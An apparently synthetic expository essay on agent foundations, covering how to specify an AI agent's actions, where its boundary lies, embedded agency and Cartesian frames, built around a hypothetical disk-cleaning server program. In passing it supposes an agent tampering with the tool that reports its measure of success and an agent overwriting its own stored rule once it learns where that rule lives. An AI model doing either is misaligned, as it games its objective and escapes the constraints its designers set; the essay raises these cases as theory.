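# Specifying what an AI agent's actions refer to: the agent's boundary and the meaning of its actions

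## What a specification of an agent has to settle

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that runs commands on a computer. To prove something about an agent, train it, or predict what it will do, people need a formal model of it, which nearly always includes a list of the actions open to the agent. These actions are written as symbols, such as "left" or "wait", and readers usually supply the meaning themselves from the symbol's name and a general picture of the situation. This works for chess, but less well for a program that can delete files, including its own. Agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies what agents are and how to describe them mathematically, covers the question of what a modeller has to add so that each symbol refers to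 something definite.

### The standard model

The usual starting point is a model with two parties that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment answers with a percept, which is whatever the agent receives at that step: a camera image, a number, a line of text, often together with a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, see no real distinction between an agent and its policy. The environment is a function too: it takes a history and the latest action, and gives a probability for each possible next percept. With *h* for the history, *a* for an action and *e* for a percept, the whole model consists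 of two tables of probabilities:

- the policy, π(*a* | *h*)
- the environment, μ(*e* | *h*, *a*)

Both tables may depend on everything that has happened so far. Much of reinforcement learning assumes instead that the latest percept contains all the agent needs to know. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) drops that assumption because the real world is too messy for it. The core of the model dates back at least to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), which describes an agent as a function from sequences of percepts to actions. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions for software that operates a phone.

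In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give the example of a player who guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. The actions are 0, 1 and 2, and a correct guess wins both coins. The percept is the number of heads together with the reward. If the coins are fair and the player guesses 1, the environment's table gives probability 1/2 to "one head, one dollar", 1/4 to "no heads, nothing" and 1/4 to "two heads, nothing". Guessing 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing 0 or 2 earns 25 cents, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time.

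### Actions as bare symbols

If we rename the three guesses x, y and z and change the tables to match, the mathematics stays the same, and the policy "always y" still earns 50 cents a round. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's example of an action set: left, right, up, down. Their definition requires only that the set be finite, so nothing in it makes "left" a movement to the left.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define the interface between agent and environment as a pair of finite sets of signals, each with at least two members. As they point out, swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so a signal counts as an action only because it comes from the agent's side.

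Renaming the actions makes no difference to the mathematics, but it can change how a trained language model behaves. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small language model on simple web tasks in which every available action had a short code. They then reassigned the codes and kept everything else fixed. The best possible policy and its return stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to between 57.1% and 68.2%, depending on the reassignment. Names therefore affect which actions a trained network picks, but they don't determine what those actions do in the world.

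For proving a theorem about all possible environments, I think it is fine to let the environment's table define an action, so that "guess 1" means whatever produces those three probabilities. But that definition doesn't help someone fill in the table for a real machine, because she needs to know which event in the machine to look at before she can assign a probability to anything that follows it.

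### A program that maintains a server

In a hypothetical example of this difficulty, a program looks after a server with a 100 GB disk. Of this, 95 GB are in use: 2 GB hold the program's own settings and its record of past percepts and actions, 8 GB hold logs, 10 GB hold backups, and 75 GB hold customers' data. Once an hour the program receives one number, the amount of free space, and outputs either "free space" or "wait". A separate script reads the output and, if it is "free space", runs a command that deletes files.

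The symbol "free space" could name at least three things here: the text that the program emits, the command that the machine executes, or the resulting state, in which the disk has more room. These don't always occur together. Suppose the program emits the phrase, the script deletes the 8 GB of logs, and a backup job writes 9 GB within the same hour. Free space drops from 5 GB to 4 GB, even though the program emitted the text and the machine ran the command. If an administrator clears 10 GB by hand, the disk has more room without any text or command. A monthly report that the agent "freed space forty times" could therefore be true under one of these meanings and false under another.

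Current papers on language-model agents also define "action" differently. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), an action consists mainly of the natural-language tokens the model generates. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on software-writing agents, defines an action as a reasoning trace plus a tool call, but its action set contains only commands for navigating, editing and executing, without the reasoning. Mu and colleagues use "semantic action" only for the operation the machine executes, together with its arguments, and calculate its probability by summing the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it. Suppose the server program emits "free space" with probability 0.3 and "clear disk" with probability 0.2, and the script runs the same command for both. Counted by text, these are two actions, but under Mu and colleagues' definition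 they are one action with probability 0.5.

Philosophers of action noticed something similar long before such programs existed. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, considers a man who, by moving his arm up and down, works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. She asks whether each true description of what he is doing describes a separate action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* illustrates the dispute with another case, in which you flick a switch, turn on the light, illuminate the room and alert a burglar. Anscombe and Donald Davidson count one action under four descriptions, while Alvin Goldman counts four actions. On Anscombe and Davidson's view, the same event can be intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar".

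A specification can leave the counting dispute open, but it has to choose a description, because the probability depends on the description. Once the program has selected "free space", it is nearly certain to emit the text, somewhat less certain to get the command executed, and less certain still to end the hour with more room on the disk.

### The questions in order

Anyone specifying the server program must first decide where the agent ends. The standard model is dualistic and places the agent outside its environment, while an embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. The server program looks much more like an embedded agent, because its files sit on the disk it is supposed to clean. The agent also includes more than its code. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the program from the architecture that runs it, and in their definitions the two together determine which actions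 follow which percepts. The same code can therefore be a formally different agent on a slower machine, where it may still be computing when the hour is up.

The program chooses between phrases if the script lies outside the agent's boundary, and between commands if it lies inside. "Wait" can be ambiguous, since a program that has decided to do nothing may look the same from outside as one that has not finished deciding. Majeed allows for a "no-action" entry in the action set and notes that inaction can have bad consequences, so an agent needs to be able to weigh it like any other action. An action may also be invalid at the moment, such as "free space" when the script finds nothing it may delete. Majeed lists several ways to treat such an action, which lead to different tables: penalize it, map it to a valid action, or count it as doing nothing.

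A specification also has to settle what each choice brings about. "Free space" does not determine which files the agent deletes, and many different states of the disk fit the description "the same server with more room".

Even if that is settled too, the program or its designer still has to compare "free space" with "wait" before either has happened, and only one of them will. Past records can be misleading. If the program has emitted "free space" only on nights when a backup job was filling the disk, the records will show little room after "free space" and plenty after "wait", even though every deletion added room.

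The choice may also never take effect. The script can time out, or an administrator can block deletions for a week without telling anyone. A model that treats the chosen action as the executed one will attribute the result to the wrong cause.

Finally, a specification has to settle whether the program could learn the effects of its actions from experience. One deletion could remove the program itself, after which no percept would arrive and no record would survive. The records of any program still running therefore contain only deletions that did not remove it, so even after a thousand deletions it could wrongly conclude that "free space" is perfectly safe.

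### Two requirements

Two requirements lie behind most of these questions. The names below are labels for them and not established technical terms.

Boundary integrity is the condition that agent and environment affect each other only through the listed actions and percepts, and that nothing else alters or reads the agent. Majeed builds this into his dualistic setup, where the two sides can influence each other or observe each other's inner workings only through a defined interface. Reading alone can violate the condition. If the backup job looked up the program's settings and wrote its files just below the level that triggers a deletion, the environment's behaviour would depend on the program's policy. μ cannot represent that dependence because it takes only a history and an action.

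Semantic precision means that each action symbol, in each state, fixes one outcome or one probability distribution over outcomes. Russell and Subramanian's model of an environment meets this condition. They keep to the deterministic case for simplicity, so their transition function takes the current state and the agent's action and returns exactly one next state. A second function determines what the agent perceives of that state.

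The server can satisfy semantic precision but fail boundary integrity. Suppose the specification defines the command "free space" as deleting files, oldest first, until at least 20 GB are free. Suppose also that the oldest files on the disk are the program's own settings and records, followed by the logs and then the backups. Starting from 5 GB free, the command deletes the program's files (7 GB free), the logs (15 GB free) and the backups (25 GB free). The starting state determines this outcome, so the command is semantically precise. But the program has lost its settings and records, and its only percept is the number 25. The specified policy computes each action from the whole history, which the program no longer has, so from then on the program follows some rule that the specification does not contain.

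If the program instead runs on a separate machine that nobody else can access, connected to the server by a cable that carries one phrase out and one number back, boundary integrity holds. But semantic precision fails if the specification defines "free space" only as "makes disk space available". Starting from 5 GB free, deleting the logs would leave 13 GB free, while deleting the backups would leave 15 GB free and no backups. Both satisfy the definition, and the specification neither picks one nor gives them probabilities. It could leave the choice to chance and still be perfectly precise. For example, if it gave deleting the logs a probability of 0.9 and deleting the backups 0.1, the average free space would be 13.2 GB.

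A complete environment table would not necessarily fix this, because μ assigns probabilities to percepts, and a percept can leave out what matters. Deleting 8 GB of logs and deleting 8 GB of customers' data both produce the number 13. A table can correctly predict 13 with certainty without showing whether the customers still have their data, so the requirement concerns outcomes.

The two failures require different checks. Semantic precision can mostly be checked on paper, by taking a state and a symbol, trying to write down the result, and seeing whether the specification allows more than one answer. This won't reveal a broken boundary, because μ returns only percepts, so the formalism cannot express an environment that rewrites π. Finding a broken boundary requires inspecting the machine to see what else can read or write the program's files.

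## Drawing the boundary between agent and environment

Anyone checking what else reads or writes the server program's files must first say which parts of the machine belong to the program. There are at least four candidates: the running process alone, the process and its 2 GB of settings and records, both of these plus the script that turns phrases into commands, and the whole server. The formal interface doesn't determine which to choose because, as Abel and colleagues pointed out, swapping the input and output signals turns the agent into the environment.

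### Agents outside and inside the environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference between dualistic and embedded agents with two characters. Alexei, the dualistic agent, plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and playing well means finding the best presses. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, the embedded agent, lives inside the environment she wants to improve, so her own choice is a fact about that environment.

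Agents like Emmy have four features, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as entangled with each other:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

The server program fits this description fairly well. It has only 2 GB for its own files, so it cannot store a copy of a 100 GB disk. If it has write access to its settings, it could change its own behaviour by rewriting them.

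The lack of channels matters most for a specification, because actions and percepts are whatever passes through the channels. The program's only specified output is one phrase an hour. But every hour it also adds an entry to its record, which takes up disk space. If each entry takes 0.5 MB, a year of entries takes about 4.4 GB, nearly all of the 5 GB that were free at the start. The program therefore changes its own percepts by adding to its record, which isn't on its list of actions.

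Copies of the agent make its channels even harder to define. An environment much larger than the agent may contain a copy with the same code and experiences, which will do whatever the agent does. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent might think it controls both copies' actions or only its own, depending on how it draws the boundary around itself.

The dualistic model has the advantage of a known method for choosing, which is to list the possible inputs to the environment and pick the one with the best outcome. The embedded description is true of the server, but Demski and Garrabrant concede that nobody can yet say, even in theory, what optimization is for an agent that lacks a function from inputs to outcomes. A modeller who needs results now has good reason to keep the dualistic model and make it nearly true by changing the machine, for example by moving the program to a separate computer.

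### Four types and four maps

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, assume a boundary and then write down what lies on each side. ("Cartesian" alludes to Descartes's separation of mind from matter.) Their model has four types of object: environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. Four maps connect them, with names adapted from a decision-making model known as the OODA loop:

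- *Observe* takes an environmental state to an observation. On the server, it takes the contents of the disk to the number of free gigabytes.
- *Orient* takes an observation, and possibly the previous internal state, to a new internal state. The program adds the number to its record.
- *Decide* takes an internal state to an action, such as "free space" whenever the latest number is below 10.
- *Execute* takes an environmental state and an action to the next environmental state. The script runs and certain files disappear.

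Each map may return probabilities. The basic model contains the four sets and every map except *decide*, so it describes an agent's situation without specifying how the agent chooses.

*Execute* is the most useful addition for a specification. Unlike the standard environment table, it returns the state of the disk, so a specification can distinguish deleting logs from deleting customers' data.

The boundary also affects what an agent's goal is about. Xu and Hubinger sort agents by whether they value environmental states, internal states, observations or actions. A server program that values room on the disk has to delete something. One that values a high reading could instead tamper with the tool that reports free space, and one that values the act of emitting "free space" would emit it every hour. If the modeller moves the reporting tool inside the boundary, the reading changes from an observation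 to an internal state, so the second program's goal changes type although nothing in the machine has changed. It is rarely possible to tell which type of goal an agent has from its behaviour, since, as Xu and Hubinger argue, utility functions of several types can usually produce the same list of actions.

They raise the main objection to their own framework, that Cartesian boundaries are "part of the map, not the territory". If an agent discovered this, they don't expect it would lose its abilities, because humans kept acting after learning that they consist of atoms. They worry more about agents that value how they decide rather than what results. Such an agent might redraw the boundary, which could change its set of actions. For instance, it could start to regard becoming a different type of agent as one of its options.

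Suppose designers build the server program to value following the rule "delete only logs". While its model places the rule inside the agent and the disk outside, changing the rule is not one of its options. Once it learns that the rule is stored in a file on the disk, its options include "overwrite the rule" as well as "free space" and "wait". Xu and Hubinger describe this kind of change as possible but report no experiment. Their argument is a reason to check how an agent models itself, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem would occur.

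### Partitions and factorings

So far the boundary has been a line around things, such as a process or a file. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) distinguishes this kind of boundary from a more general idea, a frame. In a world of objects that can each be in several states, a boundary divides the set of objects into those inside the agent and those outside, *r* = *a* ⊔ *e*. A frame factors the set of world states into agent states and environment states, *S* = *A* × *E*, so that every combination of an agent state and an environment state gives exactly one state of the world.

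A world of three switches, each on or off, has eight states. If the first switch is the agent, *A* has two states, *E* has four, and 2 × 4 = 8. Every boundary gives a frame in this way, but many frames don't come from a boundary. For example, the agent's state could be whether the first two switches agree, and the environment's state could be the positions of the second and third. Every combination of the two is possible and determines the positions of all three switches, so this is a frame, but no switch or group of switches is the agent. For an agent with two states, there are 3 boundaries and 840 frames (35 ways to split the eight states into halves, times 24 ways to pair each state in one half with a state in the other).

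Something like this could happen on a real server. For security, an engineer might split a yes-or-no setting across two disks, so that the setting is "yes" when the two stored bits differ. The program then has a setting that neither disk contains on its own. Garrabrant's own examples are genes, memes and algorithms, and he prefers frames because he expects such informational things to become more powerful relative to physical ones. The drawback is that most of the 840 frames describe nothing anyone would call an agent, while a boundary gives an engineer a file or a machine to point at. In the comments, Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries had prompted the post, proposed the terms "parts" and "factors" instead, and Garrabrant agreed that his own wording was unsatisfactory.

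Garrabrant also allows for thick boundaries, where inside and outside overlap. Suppose the program has a setting with two values and writes one of two phrases to a file, while the script keeps a note with two values. If the phrase file belongs to both sides, each side has four states. Only 8 of the 16 combinations are possible, because both sides must agree on the phrase. For either phrase, the setting and the note can take any combination of values.

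In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes two other sets independent once its values are known. People disagree about whether agent boundaries are Markov blankets. One point raised in the discussion under *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* is that a modeller may not know in advance where the agent will be at each step. For example, if the server program can move to another machine overnight, no fixed list of files will always separate it from the rest of the world.

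### Agency relative to a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer has to choose more than a boundary before she can judge whether a system has agency at all. It calls the full set of commitments she needs a "reference frame", which is different from Garrabrant's "frame". It takes four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and co-authors, and argues that each depends on such a commitment.

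To count as an agent, a system must be an individual, with a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. The system must also be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify and a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not, but a formal test depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.

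Agency also requires a goal, and an observer needs some principle for dismissing trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The last condition is that the system adapts. A server program with the fixed rule "free up space below 10 GB, otherwise wait" meets this condition only if a change of output counts as adaptation, since its rule never changes.

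Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, give no formal proof, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. I think the argument is weakest on adaptation, because the two observers no longer disagree once they say which kind of change they mean. It is stronger on goals, because two observers can agree about everything the thermostat does and still disagree about whether its goal is trivial.

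### Why some boundaries are better than others

Abel and colleagues claim only that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, which doesn't imply that every boundary is equally good. They draw part of their support from Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), which gives a case where the boundary can be chosen freely.

Jiang's example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Suppose the learner cannot tell them apart because a pre-processing step, such as shrinking the image on a screen, has removed the difference, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If that step belongs to the environment, there is only one situation and 0.5 is exactly right. If it belongs to the agent, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, and the learner's mean squared error is 0.25. A standard guarantee on the learner's average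 reward is the best achievable reward minus twice the square root of this error. The guaranteed reward is therefore 0.5 under the first boundary and 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 under the second, although the learner behaves identically and earns 0.5 on average under both.

Jiang's remedy is an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn. The example means that a performance guarantee in a specification may be incomplete until someone says which boundary it assumes. But the boundary can be drawn freely here only because the pre-processing is a fixed step that nothing else interferes with, unlike a settings file that other programs can delete.

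*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that some boundaries do not meet. It models an embedded agent as an automaton, a simple machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state, which the environment simulates. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. For any region of the grid, one can list the outside cells that help determine what the region will look like *k* steps later.

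Suppose that for some *k* the cells on this list, drawn up for the automaton's internal state, are exactly its input cells. Then, as Lewandowski and colleagues prove, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory that interacts with a partly observable environment. In other words, the standard two-party model is true of it. If anything besides the inputs can change the internal state, the proof no longer applies. The four candidates on the server do differently on this test:

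| Inside the boundary | Actions | Inputs | What else can change the inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process alone | Phrases, and writes to its files | The free-space number, and what it reads from its files | Nothing, if no other program can write to its working memory |
| Process and its files | Phrases | The free-space number | The deletion command, and anyone who edits the files |
| Process, files and script | Commands | The free-space number | The deletion command, and anyone who edits the files or the script |
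| Whole server | Messages sent to the outside | Everything that arrives by network or keyboard | Hardware faults |

The process alone passes the test if its working memory is protected, and the whole server passes except when hardware fails. But if the agent is the whole server, "free space" is no longer an action, because the deletion happens inside the agent. Drawing the boundary around the process alone keeps "free space" an action and makes the loss of the files an ordinary percept when the process opens its record and finds nothing there. The environment's table can give that event a probability. A modeller who wants to keep the files inside the agent has to protect them from the deletion command and from other users.

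An agent can still have memory if the records are left outside its boundary. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, 2026) argues that an environment can function as a learning agent's memory, and reports evidence that agents can store memory externally in spatial settings, even without intending to. On the server, the process would still have its memory, but that memory would be only as safe as the disk that stores it.

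The boundary may also move over time. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow, and uses this shift to define what it means to build knowledge. Suppose the server program at first only emits phrases and watches the number. After a hundred deletions that each added 8 GB, its designers might treat "add 8 GB" as the action and let the program plan with it. This simplifies planning, but the new action exists only while the program has that control. On a night when the backup job writes 9 GB, the program cannot "add 8 GB" by emitting its phrase. A specification with a moving boundary therefore has to state when each version of the boundary applies.

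### A causal test for decisions

Experiments can also help locate the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (*D*), but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. Its final position is *X*. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility *U* of 1 if it finds the cheese. The causal graph is *D* → *X* → *U*. Each variable has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for *D* is the mouse's rule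 for choosing, the mechanism for *X* is the slipperiness *p*, and the mechanism for *U* is the cheese's location *q*.

Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. The experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice:

1. She lowers *q* to 0.1. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with 0.70, so the mouse switches to left. She draws an arrow from the mechanism of *U* to the mechanism of *D*.
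2. She restores *q* and lowers *p* to 0.25. The probabilities again become 0.30 and 0.70, and the mouse switches. She draws an arrow from the mechanism of *X* to that of *D*.
3. She makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. No rule now does better than any other, and the mouse stops responding to changes in *q*. It had been adapting because of what its choice brought about, so *D* is a decision.
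4. She reconnects position to choice, but makes finding the cheese independent of position. The mouse stops responding to changes in *p*, so its position mattered only as a means. *U* has no further effects to cut off, so the mouse's response to *q* cannot be for the sake of anything later in the graph. *U* is therefore what the mouse is after.

An engineer could run the same kind of test on the server by rewiring the script so that "wait" triggers the deletion and "free space" does nothing. A program with a fixed rule would keep emitting "free space" at 5 GB while the disk filled up, so by this test its phrase is not a decision. If the designers retrain the program after the change, the new version will emit "wait", so the program and its training process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about thermostats and about most policies that reinforcement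 learning produces. Because the system that adapts can include more than the running program, someone who wants to know where a program's goals come from may have to put the training process inside the boundary.

The test's result depends on which variables the model includes and how it groups them. If the model omits a decision, the test labels that decision's direct effects as decisions. An engineer who records only the server's commands would conclude that the commands are the decisions, even if the real choice was between phrases, so she cannot use the test to choose between those two boundaries. Some learning systems consist of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which scores them. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate.

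The guarantee that the test finds the right agents also depends on strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The guarantee fails when a human and a robot share one goal, because the procedure then assigns all their decisions to one agent. In the abstract they reprinted in 2024, Kenton and colleagues claim to discover agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

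### How a boundary leaks

Garrabrant describes maintaining a boundary as protecting the privacy of what is inside, by keeping information in, and its free will, by keeping outside control out. Either protection can fail, and copies of the agent create separate problems. In the cases below, the boundary encloses the server program and its files, and the program follows the rule "free space below 10 GB, otherwise wait".

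- The environment alters the agent. An administrator edits the threshold in the settings from 10 GB to 3 GB. The visible symptom is that the program responds differently to the same numbers. An engineer can check this by feeding the recorded numbers to a clean copy on another machine. If the copy emits "free space" at 5 GB where the original emitted "wait", and the program uses no random numbers, something other than the percepts has changed the original.

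- The environment reads the agent. The backup job looks up the threshold and fills the disk to 1 GB above it. Starting from 20 GB free, the program emits "wait" and the next number is 11. If the engineer repeats the hour with a threshold of 12 GB, the program again emits "wait", but the next number is 13. The symptom is that the same history and action lead to different numbers.

- The environment predicts the agent. A customer studies the program's past outputs and moves her large files to a protected folder an hour before she expects a deletion. If she always uses the same formula, based only on past numbers and phrases, there is no leak, because the environment's table may depend on the history. The leak begins when she revises the formula for each new version of the program. The symptom is an environment table that gets less accurate after every update to the program, although nobody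 has touched the script or the backup job.

- The environment contains copies of the agent. A second copy of the program receives the same numbers, and each copy's script deletes a different half of the 8 GB of logs. In normal operation, the disk gains 8 GB whenever the first copy emits "free space", because the second copy emits it too. When an engineer sends the phrase to one script by hand, the disk gains only 4 GB. Which figure belongs in the specification depends on whether the boundary encloses one copy or both.

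## Deriving the set of actions from the boundary

For each of the four boundaries around the server program, the modeller listed the actions by looking at the machine and naming the phrases, commands or messages that crossed it. This method does not determine which effects of a phrase the program controls. Once the boundary is set, a modeller can instead derive the actions by working out which facts about the world depend on the agent's choice. Cartesian frames do this for a list of choices that the modeller supplies. Martin Biehl, a researcher in artificial life, starts from complete histories of a system in which the agent is not marked beforehand.

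### Options, environments and worlds

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, builds a model of an agent from three parts:

- a set *A* of options for the agent
- a set *E* of possible environments
- a function that takes an option *a* and an environment *e* and returns *a* · *e*, the possible world that results

The agent's options, the possible environments and a function giving the world that results from each pair of option and environment form a Cartesian frame over *W*, the set of possible worlds. The frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and the resulting worlds as entries. Different pairs may lead to the same world, which the stricter frames of *Boundaries vs Frames* did not allow.

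A later paper for philosophers, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), connects this to decision theory. Richard Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", and the matrix can be used to check whether the agent has that power over a given proposition.

In Garrabrant's main example, the agent either carries an umbrella (*u*) or carries none (*n*), and the environment is either rain (*r*) or sun (*s*):

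| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | *ur* | *us* |
| *n* | *nr* | *ns* |

A statement about the world corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. "The agent has an umbrella" is {*ur*, *us*}, and "it is raining" is {*ur*, *nr*}. Garrabrant then defines three kinds of power over such a set:

- The agent can ensure it if at least one row lies entirely inside the set.
- The agent can prevent it if at least one row lies entirely outside the set.
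- The agent can control it if it can both ensure and prevent it.

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the row *u* lies inside {*ur*, *us*} and the row *n* lies outside it. The agent does not control whether it rains, because each row has one world inside {*ur*, *nr*} and one outside. Of the 16 possible sets of worlds, the agent can ensure 7 and prevent 7, but it controls only the two it can both ensure and prevent, "has an umbrella" and "has no umbrella".

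Percepts are defined similarly, by what the agent can make its behaviour depend on. A set *S* is observable if, for any two rows, the agent has a row that matches the first in worlds inside *S* and the second in worlds outside *S*. To observe rain, the agent would need the option "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none", with the entries *ur* and *ns*. The matrix has no such row, so rain is not observable.

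If the agent can see the weather before it leaves home, it has two more options. It can carry the umbrella exactly when it rains (*u* ↔ *r*) or exactly when the sun shines (*u* ↔ *s*):

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | *ur* | *us* |
| *n* | *nr* | *ns* |
| *u* ↔ *r* | *ur* | *ns* |
| *u* ↔ *s* | *nr* | *us* |

Every combination of an entry from the rain column with an entry from the sun column is now a row, which makes rain observable. The agent also controls the sets {*ur*, *ns*}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, and {*nr*, *us*}, in which it doesn't. Nothing in the matrix makes *u* a more basic action than *u* ↔ *r*. We could just as well take "match" and "mismatch" as basic, and describe someone who always carries an umbrella as matching in the rain and mismatching in the sun.

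Garrabrant proves that no set *S* is both controllable and observable if there is at least one environment. Suppose that in some column, option *a*₁ produces a world inside *S* and option *a*₀ produces a world outside it. If *S* were observable, the agent would have an option that copies *a*₀ inside *S* and *a*₁ outside it. In this column, that option cannot produce a world inside *S*, because it would have to match *a*₀, whose world is outside. It cannot produce a world outside *S* either, because it would have to match *a*₁, whose world is inside. So if *S* is observable, every column must lie entirely inside or entirely outside *S*. But if *S* is controllable, one row lies entirely inside *S* and another entirely outside, so every column contains both kinds of world.

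The theorem recovers part of the dualistic model's division between actions and percepts without anyone labelling the signals. It also raises a problem about time, because an agent that acts repeatedly often responds to things it influenced earlier. Rohin Shah, who summarized the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter*, explains the solution with a chess game between Alice and Bob. The worlds are whole games, and Alice's options are policies for playing one. Bob's first move is not observable in this frame, because Alice's first move cannot depend on it. If the modeller treats Alice's first move as part of the environment, Bob's first move becomes observable for the rest of her play. Repeating this step after every move gives a sequence of frames in which Alice loses control over her past moves and gains observations. The server program needs the same treatment, because the number it reads at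 three o'clock depends on what it did at two.

### What "free space" guarantees

A frame for a single hour on the server shows how far the name of an action can be from what it guarantees. As before, the disk starts with 5 GB free, "free space" deletes 8 GB of logs, and a backup job may try to write 9 GB. If the program waits, the job fills the disk and stops. The worlds here are the amounts of free space at the end of the hour:

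| | No backup | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| "Free space" | 13 GB | 4 GB |
| "Wait" | 5 GB | 0 GB |

Someone reading "free space" would probably take it to mean "the disk ends up with more room than before". That is the set {13}, which the program can prevent by waiting but cannot ensure. "The disk is not full" is the set {13, 5, 4}, which the program can ensure by emitting "free space" but cannot prevent, because there may be no backup even if it waits. The only sets the program controls are {13, 4} and {5, 0}, which only record which phrase it emitted. Given these two environments, an accurate specification of "free space" would be "keeps the disk from filling up this hour".

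This result depends on how much detail the worlds include. Garrabrant and colleagues use a function that maps detailed worlds to coarser ones. In their example, a coarse model distinguishes whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch but ignores the colour of her socks. If two rows have the same entries, Garrabrant and colleagues treat them as the same act for the agent. In the server's frame, deleting logs and deleting the same amount of customers' data are therefore one action, but they become two once the worlds include the contents of the files.

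Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds is the question of what could guarantee that the best act in a coarse model is also the best in a finer one. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss this problem and expect Cartesian frames to help with it, but they don't claim to solve it. The server's frame gives no such guarantee because it treats the two deletions as one.

Moving the boundary changes the derived actions too. Shah gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can each press a big red button. The possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". In a frame that treats them as a team, there is only one environment, and the team controls whether the button gets pressed. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment. She can ensure that the button gets pressed by pressing it herself, but she cannot ensure that it stays unpressed, because Bob might press it.

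Garrabrant compares such agents using morphisms. A morphism translates each option of the first agent into an option of the second, and each environment of the second into an environment of the first. Combining an option of the first agent with a translated environment must give the same world as combining the translated option with the original environment. The team is at least as strong as Alice because there is a morphism from her frame to the team's, which translates the team's single environment into "Bob doesn't press". There is no morphism from the team's frame to Alice's, because none of Alice's options guarantees that the button stays unpressed.

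The frames for Alice and Bob don't determine the frame for the team. Each shows that something in the environment might press the button, but that could be the partner or a third person, Charlie. As Rohin Shah points out, the problem disappears if the worlds record who pressed the button. Someone specifying two copies of the server program separately would face a similar problem, and could solve it by recording which copy deleted which files.

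### The meteor

Garrabrant's third version of the umbrella example adds an environment in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. All four options then lead to the same world, *m*:

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | *ur* | *us* | *m* |
| *n* | *nr* | *ns* | *m* |
| *u* ↔ *r* | *ur* | *ns* | *m* |
| *u* ↔ *s* | *nr* | *us* | *m* |

The agent now controls nothing. If a set of worlds contains *m*, then every row has a world inside the set, so no option prevents it. If the set lacks *m*, then every row has a world outside the set, so no option ensures it. The agent can still "observe" the meteor, even though the agent doesn't exist in that world. A set is observable if the agent's behaviour could depend on it, and where no option makes any difference, every option meets this requirement automatically.

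The theory has an operation for this problem, called assuming, which removes environments from the frame. If we assume that no meteor strikes, we delete the third column, and the agent again controls the same four sets.

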